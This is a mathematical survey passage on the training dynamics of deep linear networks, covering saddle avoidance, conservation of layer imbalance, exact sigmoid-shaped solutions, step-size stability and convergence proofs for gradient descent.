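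Rank one is simple enough to solve. *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer* (2022) studies balanced networks in which some layer has a single node. All layers then have rank at most one, and W = s u v^T for a size s and unit vectors u and v. Inserting this into the equation for the end-to-end matrix gives

ds/dt = N s^{2-2/N} (g - s), with g = u^T Σ v,

and for each singular value σ_i

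d(u_i + v_i)/dt = s^{1-2/N} (σ_i - g)(u_i + v_i),
d(u_i - v_i)/dt = -s^{1-2/N} (σ_i + g)(u_i - v_i).

The sum u_1 + v_1, which belongs to the largest singular value, grows relative to all the other sums and differences unless it starts at zero. As it does, u and v turn toward the same direction along the first coordinate axis, and both g and s tend to σ_1. The size s may shrink for a while if g is negative, but not fast enough to stop u and v from turning.

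For Σ = diag(3, 1), W thus converges to diag(3, 0) from almost every balanced start, at any depth. This limit is the global minimum for a network with a one-node layer. One exception is the start u = v = (0, 1), where the first coordinates of u and v stay at zero and W converges to diag(0, 1), with a loss of 4.5.

### Three or more layers

The stable-manifold argument needs a direction in which the flow moves away exponentially, and a non-strict saddle has none. Such a saddle can attract a set of starting points with positive volume. For example, the flow for f(x) = x^3 is dx/dt = -3x^2, which takes every positive start to 0, although 0 is not a local minimum. Similarly, in the network with three scalar weights, every start with three equal negative weights converges to the saddle at the origin. These starts lie on a line and have zero volume, but we cannot use the Hessian to show that all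 other starts avoid the origin.

Bah and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result for three or more layers. If X has full row rank, then from almost every start W converges to the best matrix of some rank k. The theorem does not determine k, which depends on the start and can be anything from 0 up to the highest useful rank. For Σ = diag(3, 1) and layers of width 2, this excludes a limiting loss of 4.5, because all saddles at that value are strict, and leaves 0, 0.5 and 5.

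The main theorem in the earlier paper by Liao and colleagues is stronger. It states convergence to a global minimum for any number of layers, from an open and dense set of starting points. However, they prove only the case of one hidden layer and refer to an extended version for the rest. In the later paper, the same three researchers call the statement for deeper networks the overfitting conjecture, and they write that proving or disproving it requires a more refined analysis of the starting points that lead to non-strict saddles.

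The conservation law settles some of these cases, since it implies the overfitting conjecture for scalar weights at every depth N. At a saddle, the product of any N - 1 weights is zero, so at least two weights are zero. The difference of their squares is constant along the flow, so those two weights had equal absolute values at the start. All starts that lead to a saddle therefore lie in finitely many hyperplanes w_i = ±w_j, which have zero volume.

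For matrices, the conservation law can keep layers invertible. Suppose all layers are square and each imbalance matrix C_j is negative definite at the start. Since C_j stays constant and W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^T - C_j, the layers W_2 to W_N stay invertible, including in the limit. The gradient of the first layer is then zero only if W = Σ, so every such start leads to a global minimum, and the loss falls exponentially. Chitour and colleagues prove this for networks whose hidden layers never widen toward the output, and Wendin and Altafini allow the widths to grow up to some layer and shrink after it.

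With three square layers, it is enough for C_1 or C_2 to be positive or negative definite, if we allow a set of exceptions with zero volume. One layer then stays invertible. If we hold that layer fixed, the product has two free factors, so the two-layer argument shows that every saddle the flow could reach is strict.

For some starts, the conservation law does not rule out convergence to a non-strict saddle. Take three 2 × 2 layers and Σ = diag(3, 1). If C_1 and C_2 each have one positive and one negative eigenvalue, there is always a non-strict saddle with the same C_1 and C_2 and with W = diag(3, 0). The set of such starts has positive volume. The Hessian does not rule out convergence to a non-strict saddle from them either, and neither argument shows how many of them converge to one.

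These theorems therefore do not prove that almost every start reaches a global minimum for general networks with three or more layers. Bah and colleagues conjecture that this is true, without requiring distinct singular values or wide hidden layers. In their November 2025 survey, Wendin and Altafini still note that gradient methods might in principle fail to avoid non-strict saddles.

Simulations support the conjecture. Bah and colleagues solved the flow numerically for networks with 2, 5, 10 and 20 layers, from balanced starts and from random unbalanced ones, and W approached the best matrix of the permitted rank. They also tried two-layer starts with W_2 = -W_1^T, from which the exact flow converges to zero. The computed W first shrank toward zero, then escaped, probably because of numerical errors, and slowly approached the optimum. Simulated weights can therefore leave a strict saddle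 even when the exact flow does not. Testing a finite number of random starts also cannot rule out a small set of bad ones, and near a non-strict saddle, a trajectory that has converged is hard to distinguish from one moving very slowly.

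## Exact solutions and simulations of the flow

Training stops after a finite time, but LaSalle's and Łojasiewicz's theorems give no estimate of how long it needs to run. For some starting weights, one can solve the flow exactly and calculate how long each part of training takes.

### Two weights and three weights

Start the two-weight example with a = b. The weights stay equal, so a^2 + b^2 = 2ab, and the product p = ab obeys

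dp/dt = 2p(1 - p).

This is the logistic equation. The reciprocal 1/p obeys the linear equation d(1/p)/dt = 2 - 2/p, so 1/p - 1 shrinks like e^{-2t}, and

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/p_0 - 1) e^{-2t}).

The graph of the product p is a sigmoid, a curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again. From a = b = 0.01, the product starts at 0.0001 and reaches half its target at t = ln(9999)/2, or about 4.6. At half that time, the product is only 0.01 and the loss has fallen from 0.50 to 0.49. The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 2.2 units of time, and a smaller start lengthens the plateau before the rise without changing how long the rise takes.

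With three equal scalar weights, each weight obeys da/dt = a^2(1 - a^3). Near zero this is almost da/dt = a^2, whose solution is a(t) = 1/(1/a_0 - t). Starting from a_0 = 0.01, the weights therefore stay small until t is close to 100. At t = 90 each weight is 0.1, the product is 0.001 and the loss is 0.499. The product reaches half its target at about t = 99.1 and 99% of it at about t = 100.8.

Part of the difference between 4.6 and 99 comes from the smaller product, since 0.01 cubed is 0.000001. From a product of 0.0001, three equal weights need about 20.7. For N ≥ 3 equal weights, the time to leave the neighbourhood of the origin is about

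1 / ((N - 2) a_0^{N-2}),

which is 5,000 for four weights that start at 0.01. The two-weight time grows only like ln(1/a_0), because the saddle at the origin is then strict.

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) prove in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* that these escape times also hold for networks with one output and random initial weights. If the weights have overall scale s, the time to leave the origin is of order ln(1/s) for two layers and s^{-(N-2)} for N ≥ 3 layers.

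### Singular values learned one at a time

Saxe and colleagues extended the two-weight solution to matrices. They assume whitened inputs and a special start, which in the reduced form is W_1 = R D_1 and W_2 = D_2 R^T, with R orthogonal and D_1 and D_2 diagonal. The flow preserves this form, so each singular value σ of the target has its own pair of weights and evolves independently of the others. If the two weights in a pair are equal, their product u obeys du/dt = 2u(σ - u), and

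u(t) = σ e^{2σt} / (e^{2σt} - 1 + σ/u_0).

The product reaches σ/2 at time ln(σ/u_0 - 1)/(2σ), so the network learns larger singular values first. For Σ = diag(3, 1) and u_0 = 0.0001 in both pairs, the formula gives the following values.

| Time | First product (target 3) | Second product (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.0007 | 4.88 |
| 2.5 | 2.973 | 0.015 | 0.486 |
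| 4.6 | 3.000 | 0.497 | 0.126 |
| 6 | 3.000 | 0.942 | 0.002 |

The loss falls in two steps. Between them, the end-to-end matrix is close to diag(3, 0), a saddle with loss 0.5. The time between the two steps is about ln(1/u_0)/3 - 0.18, so a smaller u_0 brings the trajectory closer to the saddle and keeps it there longer.

The order of learning depends on the initial values as well as on the singular values. If the first pair starts with a product of 10^{-12} and the second with 0.01, the second is half learned at time 2.3 and the first only at time 4.8, and the trajectory passes near diag(0, 1) instead. Wendin and Altafini give a similar counterexample and note that, for independent pairs, largest-first order is guaranteed only if all pairs start at the same small value. They leave open whether this order always occurs when the singular directions interact.

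From a general start they do interact. Let a_i be the column of W_1 that belongs to input direction i, and b_i the row of W_2 that belongs to output direction i. The loss of a two-layer network is then

Σ_i (σ_i - a_i · b_i)^2 / 2 + Σ_{i≠j} (a_i · b_j)^2 / 2.

The first sum makes a_i and b_i grow together, while the second pushes a_i and b_j apart until they are orthogonal. Saxe and colleagues simulated this full system from small random weights, with 32 input patterns, 32 hidden nodes and 1,000 outputs. The sigmoid formula matched the learning curves reasonably well, but the simulated networks learned somewhat later than predicted. Saxe and colleagues attribute this delay to the competition created by the second sum.

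For N layers that start in the same way, with equal weights, each product obeys

du/dt = N u^{2-2/N} (σ - u).

With σ = 1 and u_0 = 0.0001, this equation gives a time to reach 1/2 that rises from 4.6 for two layers to about 226 for 16, then falls to about 85 for 100. But the sharpness at the minimum is N, so gradient descent needs a step size proportional to 1/N. The number of steps is therefore roughly proportional to N times the flow time, a product that keeps rising with depth but levels off at about 10,000. Saxe and colleagues checked this on the MNIST handwritten digits with networks of 3 to 100 layers (counting the input layer) that started from independent pairs, and tried 20 step sizes at each depth. The number of steps levelled off, and the best step size fell in proportion to 1/N.

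### Solutions for unbalanced starts

If the two weights differ, the constant c = a^2 - b^2 enters the equation, dp/dt = sqrt(c^2 + 4p^2)(1 - p). For c > 0, the substitution 2p = c sinh θ turns this into

dθ/dt = 2 - c sinh θ,

which one can integrate in closed form. Saxe and colleagues solve the same case in their appendix, though they print ab = c sinh θ, without the factor of one half.

The initial weights a = 1 and b = 0.0001 have the same product as a = b = 0.01, but the product reaches 1/2 at about time 0.6 instead of 4.6, because the large weight gives the small one a large gradient from the beginning. From a = 10 and b = 0, the product reaches 1/2 at time 0.007. The weights end at about (10.0005, 0.1), so the network fits the data while its weights hardly move.

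Researchers call this the lazy regime: the hidden layer keeps almost the same representation of the inputs throughout training, and the loss falls exponentially. In the rich regime the representation changes, and the loss goes through plateaus. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve a family of two-layer flows that connects the two. They assume whitened inputs, a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, and

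W_2^T W_2 - W_1 W_1^T = λI

at the start, for some number λ. Every hidden direction then has the same imbalance. Earlier solutions of this type needed λ = 0.

Stack W_1^T on top of W_2 to form one matrix Q. The blocks of QQ^T contain the end-to-end matrix W_2 W_1 and also W_1^T W_1 and W_2 W_2^T, which describe the representation in the hidden layer. From the flow of the layers one gets

d(QQ^T)/dt = F QQ^T + QQ^T F - (QQ^T)^2,

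where F has the diagonal blocks -(λ/2)I and (λ/2)I and the off-diagonal blocks Σ^T and Σ. This is a matrix Riccati equation, the matrix counterpart of the logistic equation, and it has an explicit solution for the same reason.

The eigenvalues of F determine how fast the network learns. Each singular value σ contributes the eigenvalues ±sqrt(σ^2 + λ^2/4), and the network approaches σ at a rate of twice the positive eigenvalue. For Σ = diag(3, 1), the rates are 6 and 2 when λ = 0. When λ = 10 they are 11.7 and 10.2, so the network learns both singular values almost together and the plateau between them disappears.

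Dominé and colleagues argue that a common random initialization approximately satisfies their condition in very wide networks. The exact condition is exceptional, however. Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, asks for which starts the end-to-end matrix of a two-layer network obeys one equation of its own for every smooth loss. If the hidden layer is wider than both the input and the output, and the network has more than one input or output, continuously distributed random weights have probability zero of being such a start. In the exceptional cases the equation is

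dW/dt = sqrt(κ^2 I + WW^T) G + G sqrt(κ^2 I + W^T W),

where G is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W and κ is a constant. With one input and one output it reduces to the two-weight formula, with κ = |c|/2. Tao's theorem leaves room for approximate equations, and for simpler ones that work for a single loss.

### How fast the loss falls

With one input, one output and any number of hidden nodes, a short calculation shows why imbalance speeds up the flow. Write w_1 and w_2 for the two weight vectors, p for their product and S = ||w_1||^2 + ||w_2||^2. For a cost f(p), the flow gives

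dp/dt = -f'(p) S, dS/dt = -4p f'(p).

The quantity k = S^2 - 4p^2 is therefore constant, and dp/dt = -f'(p) sqrt(k + 4p^2). Two flows that start with the same product move through the same values of p in the same order, and the one with the larger k is always ahead. This is the comparison theorem of de Oliveira and colleagues, and it holds for every cost in their class because k comes from the two-layer structure alone.

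For the squared loss, dL/dt = -2SL and S is at least sqrt(k), so the loss falls at least as fast as e^{-2 sqrt(k) t} from every start with k > 0. The remaining starts have w_1 = w_2^T or w_1 = -w_2^T. If w_1 = -w_2^T, the flow converges to the saddle. Starts with w_1 = w_2^T eventually converge exponentially, after a plateau whose length depends on how small the initial weights are.

Larger networks have a similar bound. Wendin and Altafini show that the loss decreases at a relative rate of at least

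Σ_j Π_{i<j} λ_min(W_i^T W_i) Π_{i>j} λ_min(W_i W_i^T),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. One positive term that stays away from zero is enough for exponential convergence. The difficulty is that the eigenvalues change during training. If a hidden layer is narrower than both of its neighbours, moreover, every term contains a zero factor and the bound is useless.

With suitable imbalances between the weights, a guaranteed convergence rate holds along every trajectory. Suppose three scalar weights satisfy w_2^2 - w_1^2 = 1 and w_3^2 - w_2^2 = 1. The conservation law keeps w_2^2 at least 1 and w_3^2 at least 2, so the loss falls at least as fast as e^{-4t}, even if w_1 starts at zero. By contrast, three equal weights that start at 0.01 need about 99 units of time to get halfway to the target. For matrices, Wendin and Altafini derive guaranteed rates from the eigenvalues of the imbalance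 matrices, provided that enough of these eigenvalues have the right sign.

Flow time overstates this speed-up for gradient descent. At a minimum of the two-weight example, the sharpness is sqrt(c^2 + 4), which is 2 for balanced weights and about 10.2 for c = 10. With c = 10, the flow therefore converges about five times faster near the minimum, but gradient descent must take steps smaller by the same factor. These effects cancel, so gradient descent gains only from the shorter plateau.

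Balanced initializations near a saddle have the weakest guarantees. *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer* bounds the convergence time for balanced networks with a one-node layer, where W = s u v^T. In the worst case, training has three stages. First, u and v turn until their alignment with the top singular direction is no longer negative, while the size s may shrink. Second, s keeps shrinking until u and v fit the target well enough for s to grow. Exponential convergence begins in the third stage. For three or more layers, the bounds for the first two stages are only powers of t, and with three layers s can fall as fast as t^{-3}.

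### Depth and training time on hard tasks

An exponential rate near the minimum can also describe only the very end of training. Watanabe and colleagues consider a network with one output, where the variances of the inputs decrease across directions as a power law and the coefficients of the target also follow a power law. A number q > 0 combines the two exponents. If q is below 1, much of the target lies in directions where the inputs hardly vary, so the task is hard.

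The size of the end-to-end matrix W sets the speed of all the layers. If the layers are nearly balanced, depth multiplies the speed by about ||W||^{2-2/N}. Watanabe and colleagues measure time with a clock τ that runs faster by this factor. On this clock the loss falls like τ^{-q} at every depth. For q < 1, ||W||^2 grows like τ^{1-q}, so

dτ/dt is proportional to τ^{(1-q)(N-1)/N}.

Integrating this and substituting the result into τ^{-q} gives a loss that falls like t^{-r}, with r = qN/(1 + q(N - 1)). For q = 0.4, the exponent r is 0.4 with one layer, 0.57 with two and 0.67 with three. Cutting the loss tenfold then takes about 316, 56 and 32 times as much training time, respectively. For q > 1, the norm of W stays bounded and the exponent is q at every depth. An earlier analysis predicted that depth would not affect the exponent for any task. Watanabe and colleagues object that it applied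 a relation derived for two layers to deeper networks.

The power law ends once the network starts to learn the direction with the smallest variance, and the loss then decays exponentially in τ. The power law lasts longer with more input dimensions. In simulations with standard random weights and up to 8,192 input dimensions, the measured exponents approached the predicted ones as the dimension grew, though more slowly for deeper networks. Deeper linear networks also reduced the loss faster on a regression task built from images, with q about 0.48.

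For small initial weights, the exponents apply to time measured from when the weights leave the origin, and leaving takes longer in deep networks. The analysis also covers only the flow. The factor ||W||^{2-2/N} that speeds up the flow also raises the sharpness, so gradient descent needs smaller steps as W grows and may lose much of the speedup.

### Simulations from general starts

There is no formula for the solution when a network has many layers and arbitrary weights, so researchers solve the flow numerically. Wendin and Altafini simulated the network with 198 weights from one start near the origin and one far from it. From the near start, the network learned the four singular values one by one, from largest to smallest, and each stayed fixed afterwards. All five layers contributed about equally to each singular value, so each layer had four large singular values and the others stayed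 small. From the far start, the network learned the singular values in no visible order, the layers contributed unequally, and convergence was orders of magnitude faster. Both runs ended at a global minimum.

The same near-balance explains the long plateaus. After the network learns one singular value, every layer has one large singular value and the rest are close to zero, so the trajectory is near a non-strict saddle.

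Alignment between neighbouring layers was less regular. When the target's singular values were 1.5 apart, the singular vectors of neighbouring layers nearly lined up. When the singular values came in pairs only 0.1 apart, learning the first of a pair improved the alignment and learning the second disturbed it.

Bah and colleagues used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which follows a differential equation much more closely than gradient descent does with steps of the same size. Their autoencoders had d inputs and a first hidden layer of width d/2, and were trained on 3d random examples. In their other runs, the target was a product of random matrices with rank 2 for 20 inputs and rank 20 for 200 inputs. Convergence was slower with more layers, more inputs and higher rank. Balanced initializations converged slightly faster than random ones. This does not contradict the speed-up from imbalance,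 because the two kinds of initialization also had different end-to-end matrices.

### What a finite run can establish

The two-weight example shows how simulated weights can escape from a saddle to which the exact flow converges, as they did in the runs of Bah and colleagues. From a = 1 and b = -1 the exact solution is

a(t) = -b(t) = 1/sqrt(2e^{2t} - 1),

which tends to the saddle at the origin. Suppose a rounding error makes the sum a + b equal to 10^{-16} instead of 0. Since the sum grows like e^t while the difference shrinks like e^{-t}, the two are equal at about t = 18. Until then the gradient keeps falling, to a size of about 10^{-8}. Many stopping rules would end the run there and report convergence. The product reaches half its target at about t = 37.

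The delay can be far longer near a non-strict saddle. Suppose one run starts with three weights of 0.001 and another with three weights of -0.001. The first reaches a global minimum after about 1,000 units of time, and the second converges to the saddle. At t = 500, both losses are 0.5 to seven decimal places, and both gradients are smaller than 0.00001.

Convergence to a global minimum is easier to establish. The flow converges to a critical point, and its loss never rises. If no hidden layer is narrower than the output and the target has full rank, the lowest loss at any saddle is half the square of the target's smallest singular value. For Σ = diag(3, 1) this is 0.5, so once the loss is below 0.5 the flow must end at a global minimum. A computer can check this condition in finite time, but the conclusion then applies to the exact flow from the computed weights, which may differ slightly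 from the flow from the original start.

Successful runs from random starts give only a statistical bound on the fraction of starts that fail. If 1,000 independent random starts all reach a global minimum, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of starts fail. This is weaker than the conjecture for three or more layers, which is that the set of failing starts has zero volume.

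## Proofs for gradient descent with finite steps

The convergence proofs for gradient flow use three facts: the loss never rises, the imbalance between layers stays constant, and the weights travel only a finite distance. Gradient descent with a finite step size η can violate all three. If η is small enough, each holds in a weaker form, and how small η must be depends on the starting weights.

### When a step lowers the loss

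Let g be the gradient at the current weights θ, and let β be an upper bound on the eigenvalues of the Hessian between the old weights and the new ones. Taylor's theorem gives

L(θ - ηg) ≤ L(θ) - η(1 - ηβ/2) ||g||^2,

so the loss falls if η < 2/β. If one β were valid everywhere, a single η would make the loss a Lyapunov function on the whole space. Textbook proofs usually assume such a β. Patel and Berahas (2024), in *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, point out that linear networks with three or more layers do not have one. The two-weight example does not have one either, because the second derivative of its loss with respect to b is a^2.

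In that example we can write down the effect of a step exactly. Let r = 1 - ab be the residual. One step changes it to

r [1 - η(a^2 + b^2) - η^2 ab r],

and the loss r^2/2 falls exactly when the bracket lies strictly between -1 and 1. At a = b = 3 with η = 0.5, the bracket is 10. Both weights go from 3 to -9 to 351, and the run diverges. On the line a = b this happens whenever a^2 > 1 + 2/η. With η = 0.01, it happens from about a = b = 14.2 upward. Every step size has such starts.

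When a^2 = 1 + 2/η exactly, the weights alternate forever between two points. With η = 0.5, these are (√5, √5) and (-√5, -√5), and the loss is 8 at both. The weights stay bounded and the loss never rises, but the weights never approach a critical point. LaSalle's principle has a version for discrete steps with nearly the same proof, but in that version the set where the loss stops falling can contain cycles like this one.

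Gradient descent can diverge even if the steps shrink over time. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the weights that start at 3 go to -21, then 4,599, then about -3 × 10^10. Patel and Berahas construct functions on which gradient descent with shrinking steps diverges while the gradient stays away from zero. They also prove that if the weights stay bounded, the gradient tends to zero, and the limit points form a connected set that is either a single point or infinite. Boundedness must be proved separately, as it must for the flow.

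### Sharpness and the stability threshold

Suppose gradient descent is close to a minimum p, with a small deviation δ. To first order, one step turns δ into (I - ηH)δ, where H is the Hessian at p. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies the deviation by 1 - ηλ. The deviation shrinks if 0 < λ < 2/η. If λ > 2/η, it changes sign at each step and grows. The largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, therefore decides whether the minimum is stable:

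η < 2 / sharpness.

Directions along a surface of minima have eigenvalue zero, and the deviation in those directions neither grows nor shrinks to first order.

Every global minimum of a deep linear network is stable under gradient flow, but only the flatter ones are stable under gradient descent. On the curve ab = 1, the sharpness is a^2 + b^2. With a step size of 0.5, the stable minima are those with sharpness below 4, which for positive weights means a between about 0.52 and 1.93. The flattest minima, (1, 1) and (-1, -1), have sharpness 2, so no minimum on the curve is stable if the step size is above 1.

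Gradient descent can converge to an unstable minimum, but only if a step lands exactly on it. Near such a minimum, the bracketed factor in the formula for r is below -1, so any nonzero residual grows in magnitude. The set of starting points from which the residual becomes exactly zero at some step near an unstable minimum has zero volume.

### The imbalance decays

A step in the two-weight example replaces a by a + ηbr and b by b + ηar. The sum a + b is therefore multiplied by 1 + ηr and the difference a - b by 1 - ηr. Multiplying the two gives

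new (a^2 - b^2) = (a^2 - b^2)(1 - η^2 r^2).

The terms of order η cancel, which is why the flow conserves the imbalance. The remaining term, of order η^2, shrinks the imbalance at every step where |ηr| is below √2 and the residual is not zero.

Starting from (2, 0) with η = 0.5, gradient descent takes the following steps.

| Step | Weights | Residual r | a^2 - b^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 |
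| 1 | (2, 1) | -1 | 3 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0) | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.75) | -0.125 | 1.69 |
| Limit | (1.46, 0.68) | 0 | 1.68 |

For the first two steps the loss stays at 0.5, but the imbalance drops from 4 to 2.25. The weights then converge to a minimum with sharpness 2.61. The flow from the same start ends at (2.058, 0.486), where the sharpness is 4.47. Gradient descent with this step size could not settle there because the sharpness is above 2/η = 4. With smaller steps, gradient descent ends closer to the flow's end point, at (1.832, 0.546) for η = 0.4 and (2.044, 0.489) for η = 0.1.

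For weight matrices, let G_j be the gradient with respect to layer j. The same cancellation shows that one step changes the imbalance matrix C_j by

η^2 (G_j G_j^T - G_{j+1}^T G_{j+1}).

A gradient descent step can create imbalance as well as remove it. For example, suppose both layers start as the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so they are balanced, and the target has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). After one step, the imbalance is η^2 diag(1, -1).

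The total drift in the imbalance is nevertheless limited. Suppose each step lowers the loss by at least σ η ||∇L||^2, for some fixed σ between 0 and 1. Because the loss cannot fall below zero, the sum of η ||∇L||^2 over all steps is at most L(0)/σ, just as the initial loss bounds the integral of the squared gradient norm for the flow. Each step changes the imbalance by at most a constant times η^2 ||∇L||^2, so the total drift is at most a constant times η L(0), no matter how long training runs.

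### Convergence to a single critical point

Łojasiewicz's argument also carries over to discrete steps. Mahony and colleagues consider any sequence of points x_k for which

f(x_k) - f(x_{k+1}) ≥ σ ||∇f(x_k)|| ||x_{k+1} - x_k||

with a fixed σ > 0, and which stops moving when f stops falling. If f is analytic, the sequence either goes to infinity or converges to a single point.

The proof again bounds the length of the path. Let f_k = f(x_k), with a constant subtracted from f so that it tends to 0. The function s^{1-ρ} is concave, so each step lowers f^{1-ρ} by at least (1 - ρ) f_k^{-ρ} (f_k - f_{k+1}). By the condition above and Łojasiewicz's inequality, this is at least σc(1 - ρ) times the length of the step. Summing this inequality over all steps bounds their total length.

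For gradient descent the step has length η ||∇f||, so the condition requires the loss to fall by at least σ η ||∇f||^2. The Taylor bound guarantees this with σ = 1 - ηβ/2. Mahony and colleagues also cover line-search methods, which adjust each step until the function has fallen enough. The theorem does not guarantee that the limit is a critical point. If the steps shrink too quickly, the sequence can stop before reaching one, as the flow can with a decaying learning rate, so the step sizes must add up to infinity.

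What remains is to show that the weights stay bounded, and here the argument seems to go in a circle. The loss falls only if the curvature is limited, which requires bounded weights. Bounded weights require a small imbalance, and the bound on the imbalance assumes that the loss has been falling. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* resolves this by induction over the steps, for data with XX^T of full rank. Norms of matrices in this proof mean the largest singular value. Suppose that up to step k every imbalance has norm at most δ and the loss has not exceeded L(0). Then:

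1. Every layer satisfies ||W_j||^2 ≤ ||W||^{2/N} + (N+1)^2 δ. As for the flow, the loss bounds ||W||, here by M = (√(2L(0)) + ||Y||)/σ_min(X), where σ_min is the smallest singular value, so ||W_j||^2 is at most K = M^{2/N} + (N+1)^2 δ.
2. The eigenvalues of the Hessian along the next step are at most B = 2eN K^{N-1} ||X||^2 + √e N K^{N/2-1} ||XY^T||.
3. If η ≤ 2(1 - σ)/B, the next step lowers the loss by at least σ η ||∇L||^2.
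4. If the initial imbalance was at most αδ, with α < 1, and η ≤ σ(1 - α)δ/(2L(0)), the imbalance is still at most δ after that step.

The induction then continues with step k + 1. The theorem's only assumptions about the step sizes are that they satisfy the two conditions on η for some σ and that they add up to infinity, so they may be constant or vary. Gradient descent then converges to a critical point for any depth and any layer widths. Unlike the flow theorem, this result depends on the initialization, because the conditions involve L(0), M and the initial imbalance.

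The second theorem of the same paper describes which critical points gradient descent converges to. It assumes that the starting weights lie in a bounded set and that the step size is small enough for all of them. The steps must be constant, or tend to zero no faster than a multiple of 1/k. From almost every start in the set, two-layer networks converge to a global minimum, and for deeper networks W converges to the best matrix of some rank, as under gradient flow. The theorem does not cover step sizes that adapt to the weights during training.

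Gradient descent and gradient flow converge to saddles from different starting points. In the two-weight example, gradient descent can jump onto the line b = -a, which leads to the saddle at the origin. This happens when 1 + ηr = 0, that is, when ab = 1 + 1/η. With η = 0.5, the first step from (2, 1.5) lands on (0.5, -0.5), and the weights then converge to the origin, whereas the flow from (2, 1.5) reaches a global minimum. With this step size, the starting points from which gradient descent fails to reach a global minimum include the curve ab = 3, the points that land on this curve after one step, and so on.

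Each of these sets still has zero volume. Gradient descent applies a polynomial map to the weights, and such a map can send a region of positive volume onto a curve only if its Jacobian determinant is zero everywhere. In the two-weight example the determinant at the origin is 1 - η^2, so this cannot happen for η = 0.5.

### Linear rates

Proving convergence to a critical point does not by itself give a rate. A rate also requires that the weights stay away from saddles. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018) ensure this in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* by choosing the initial weights carefully. They assume whitened data, so that the loss is ||W - Φ||^2/2 for a target matrix Φ, and hidden layers at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output dimensions. The initial weights must satisfy two conditions.

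- W has a deficiency margin c > 0, meaning that its distance to Φ is at most σ_min(Φ) - c. Every matrix at least as close to Φ then has all its singular values at or above c.
- The weights are nearly balanced, with an imbalance of at most c^2 / (256 N^3 ||Φ||^{2(N-1)/N}).

Because the loss never rises, the first condition holds throughout training, and W never comes close to a matrix of lower rank. The saddles of this loss all have lower rank than the target, so even the non-strict ones of deep networks are out of reach. For balanced weights, the flow of W moves at least c^{2(N-1)/N} times as fast as it would in a network with one layer. Gradient descent keeps half of this speed in the proof, and since the squared gradient with respect to W is twice the loss, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 - η c^{2(N-1)/N}. The step size must satisfy

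η ≤ c^{(4N-2)/N} / (6144 N^3 ||Φ||^{(6N-4)/N}).

Neither condition on the initial weights can be dropped. The weights (500, 0.0005) have product 0.25, which gives a positive margin for the target 1, but they are very unbalanced. With η = 0.0001, each step at first multiplies the residual by about -24. The loss goes from 0.28 to about 160 and then to about 93,000, and the run diverges.

The margin is a strong requirement. Setting every layer to the identity satisfies it if the target is within distance 0.5 of the identity. For a network with one output and small balanced random weights, Arora and colleagues show that the requirement is met with probability close to 0.5. A small random W is as likely to point away from the target as toward it, and its loss is below that of the zero matrix only if it points toward the target.

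They tested the role of balance on a regression problem with 2,565 gas-sensor examples, using networks of three and eight layers. With independent random weights in each layer, the networks converged quickly only within a limited range of initial scales, which was much narrower for eight layers. Outside that range, many runs had not converged after a million steps. With balanced random weights, both networks converged quickly at nearly every scale tried. Weights that started nearly balanced also stayed nearly balanced throughout training, as the theorem predicts.

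*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) gives a rate for two layers, assuming instead that the support gap, a number computed from the covariance of the initial weights, is positive. The loss decays exponentially if the steps are small enough, and the guaranteed exponent approaches that of the flow as the step size shrinks. The proof again controls the accumulated error in the conservation law. For stochastic gradient descent on a regularized loss, Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* that the weights stay bounded and approach the set of critical points.

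### How far gradient descent strays from the flow

A different strategy is to prove that gradient descent stays close to the flow and then reuse what is known about the flow. The theorem of Elkabetz and Cohen that small enough steps keep gradient descent near the flow for any fixed time comes with an explicit condition on η. Let β bound the size of the Hessian near the flow's trajectory, γ the size of the gradient, and let -m(t) be a lower bound on the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue near the trajectory at time t. During a step, gradient descent keeps using the gradient from the start of the step, which is out of date by at most βγη. The resulting error then grows at a rate of at most m(t). If both start at the same weights, they stay within ε of each other up to time T as long as

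η < ε / (βγ ∫_0^t exp(∫_s^t m(u) du) ds) for all t up to T.

If the loss is strongly convex, m is negative, so earlier errors decay and one step size works for all time. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the permitted step size shrinks like 1/T. The exponential worst case arises only when m is positive.

For deep linear networks the smallest eigenvalue can be arbitrarily negative. With three scalar weights (0, 0, w), the Hessian has the eigenvalue -|w|. But a flow that starts near zero never visits such points, because the conservation law keeps the layers at similar sizes. Elkabetz and Cohen use this to show that the smallest eigenvalue along the trajectory is at least about

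-(N - 1) √(min(d_0, d_N)) ||∇f(W)|| ||W||^{1-2/N},

where f is the loss as a function of W. For three scalar weights and target 1, this is never below -0.95, and it tends to zero as the network approaches the target. They call such trajectories roughly convex.

In the two-weight example with a = b, the smallest eigenvalue is negative only until the product reaches 1/3. Starting from a = b = 0.01, a small error along the line a = b grows about 38-fold until then and shrinks afterwards. Finite steps mainly delay training. With η = 0.1, the product reaches half its target at about time 4.8, compared with 4.6 for gradient flow.

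Elkabetz and Cohen use this bound to prove that gradient descent converges on networks of any depth with one output, whitened data and balanced weights, provided the initial W has norm at most 0.2 and does not point exactly away from the target. If the input has more than one dimension, random balanced weights meet the last condition with probability one, whereas the deficiency margin condition fails about half the time. The number of steps in the theorem grows exponentially with depth. They cite a proof by Ohad Shamir that, under mild conditions, exponential growth is unavoidable when every layer has a single weight.

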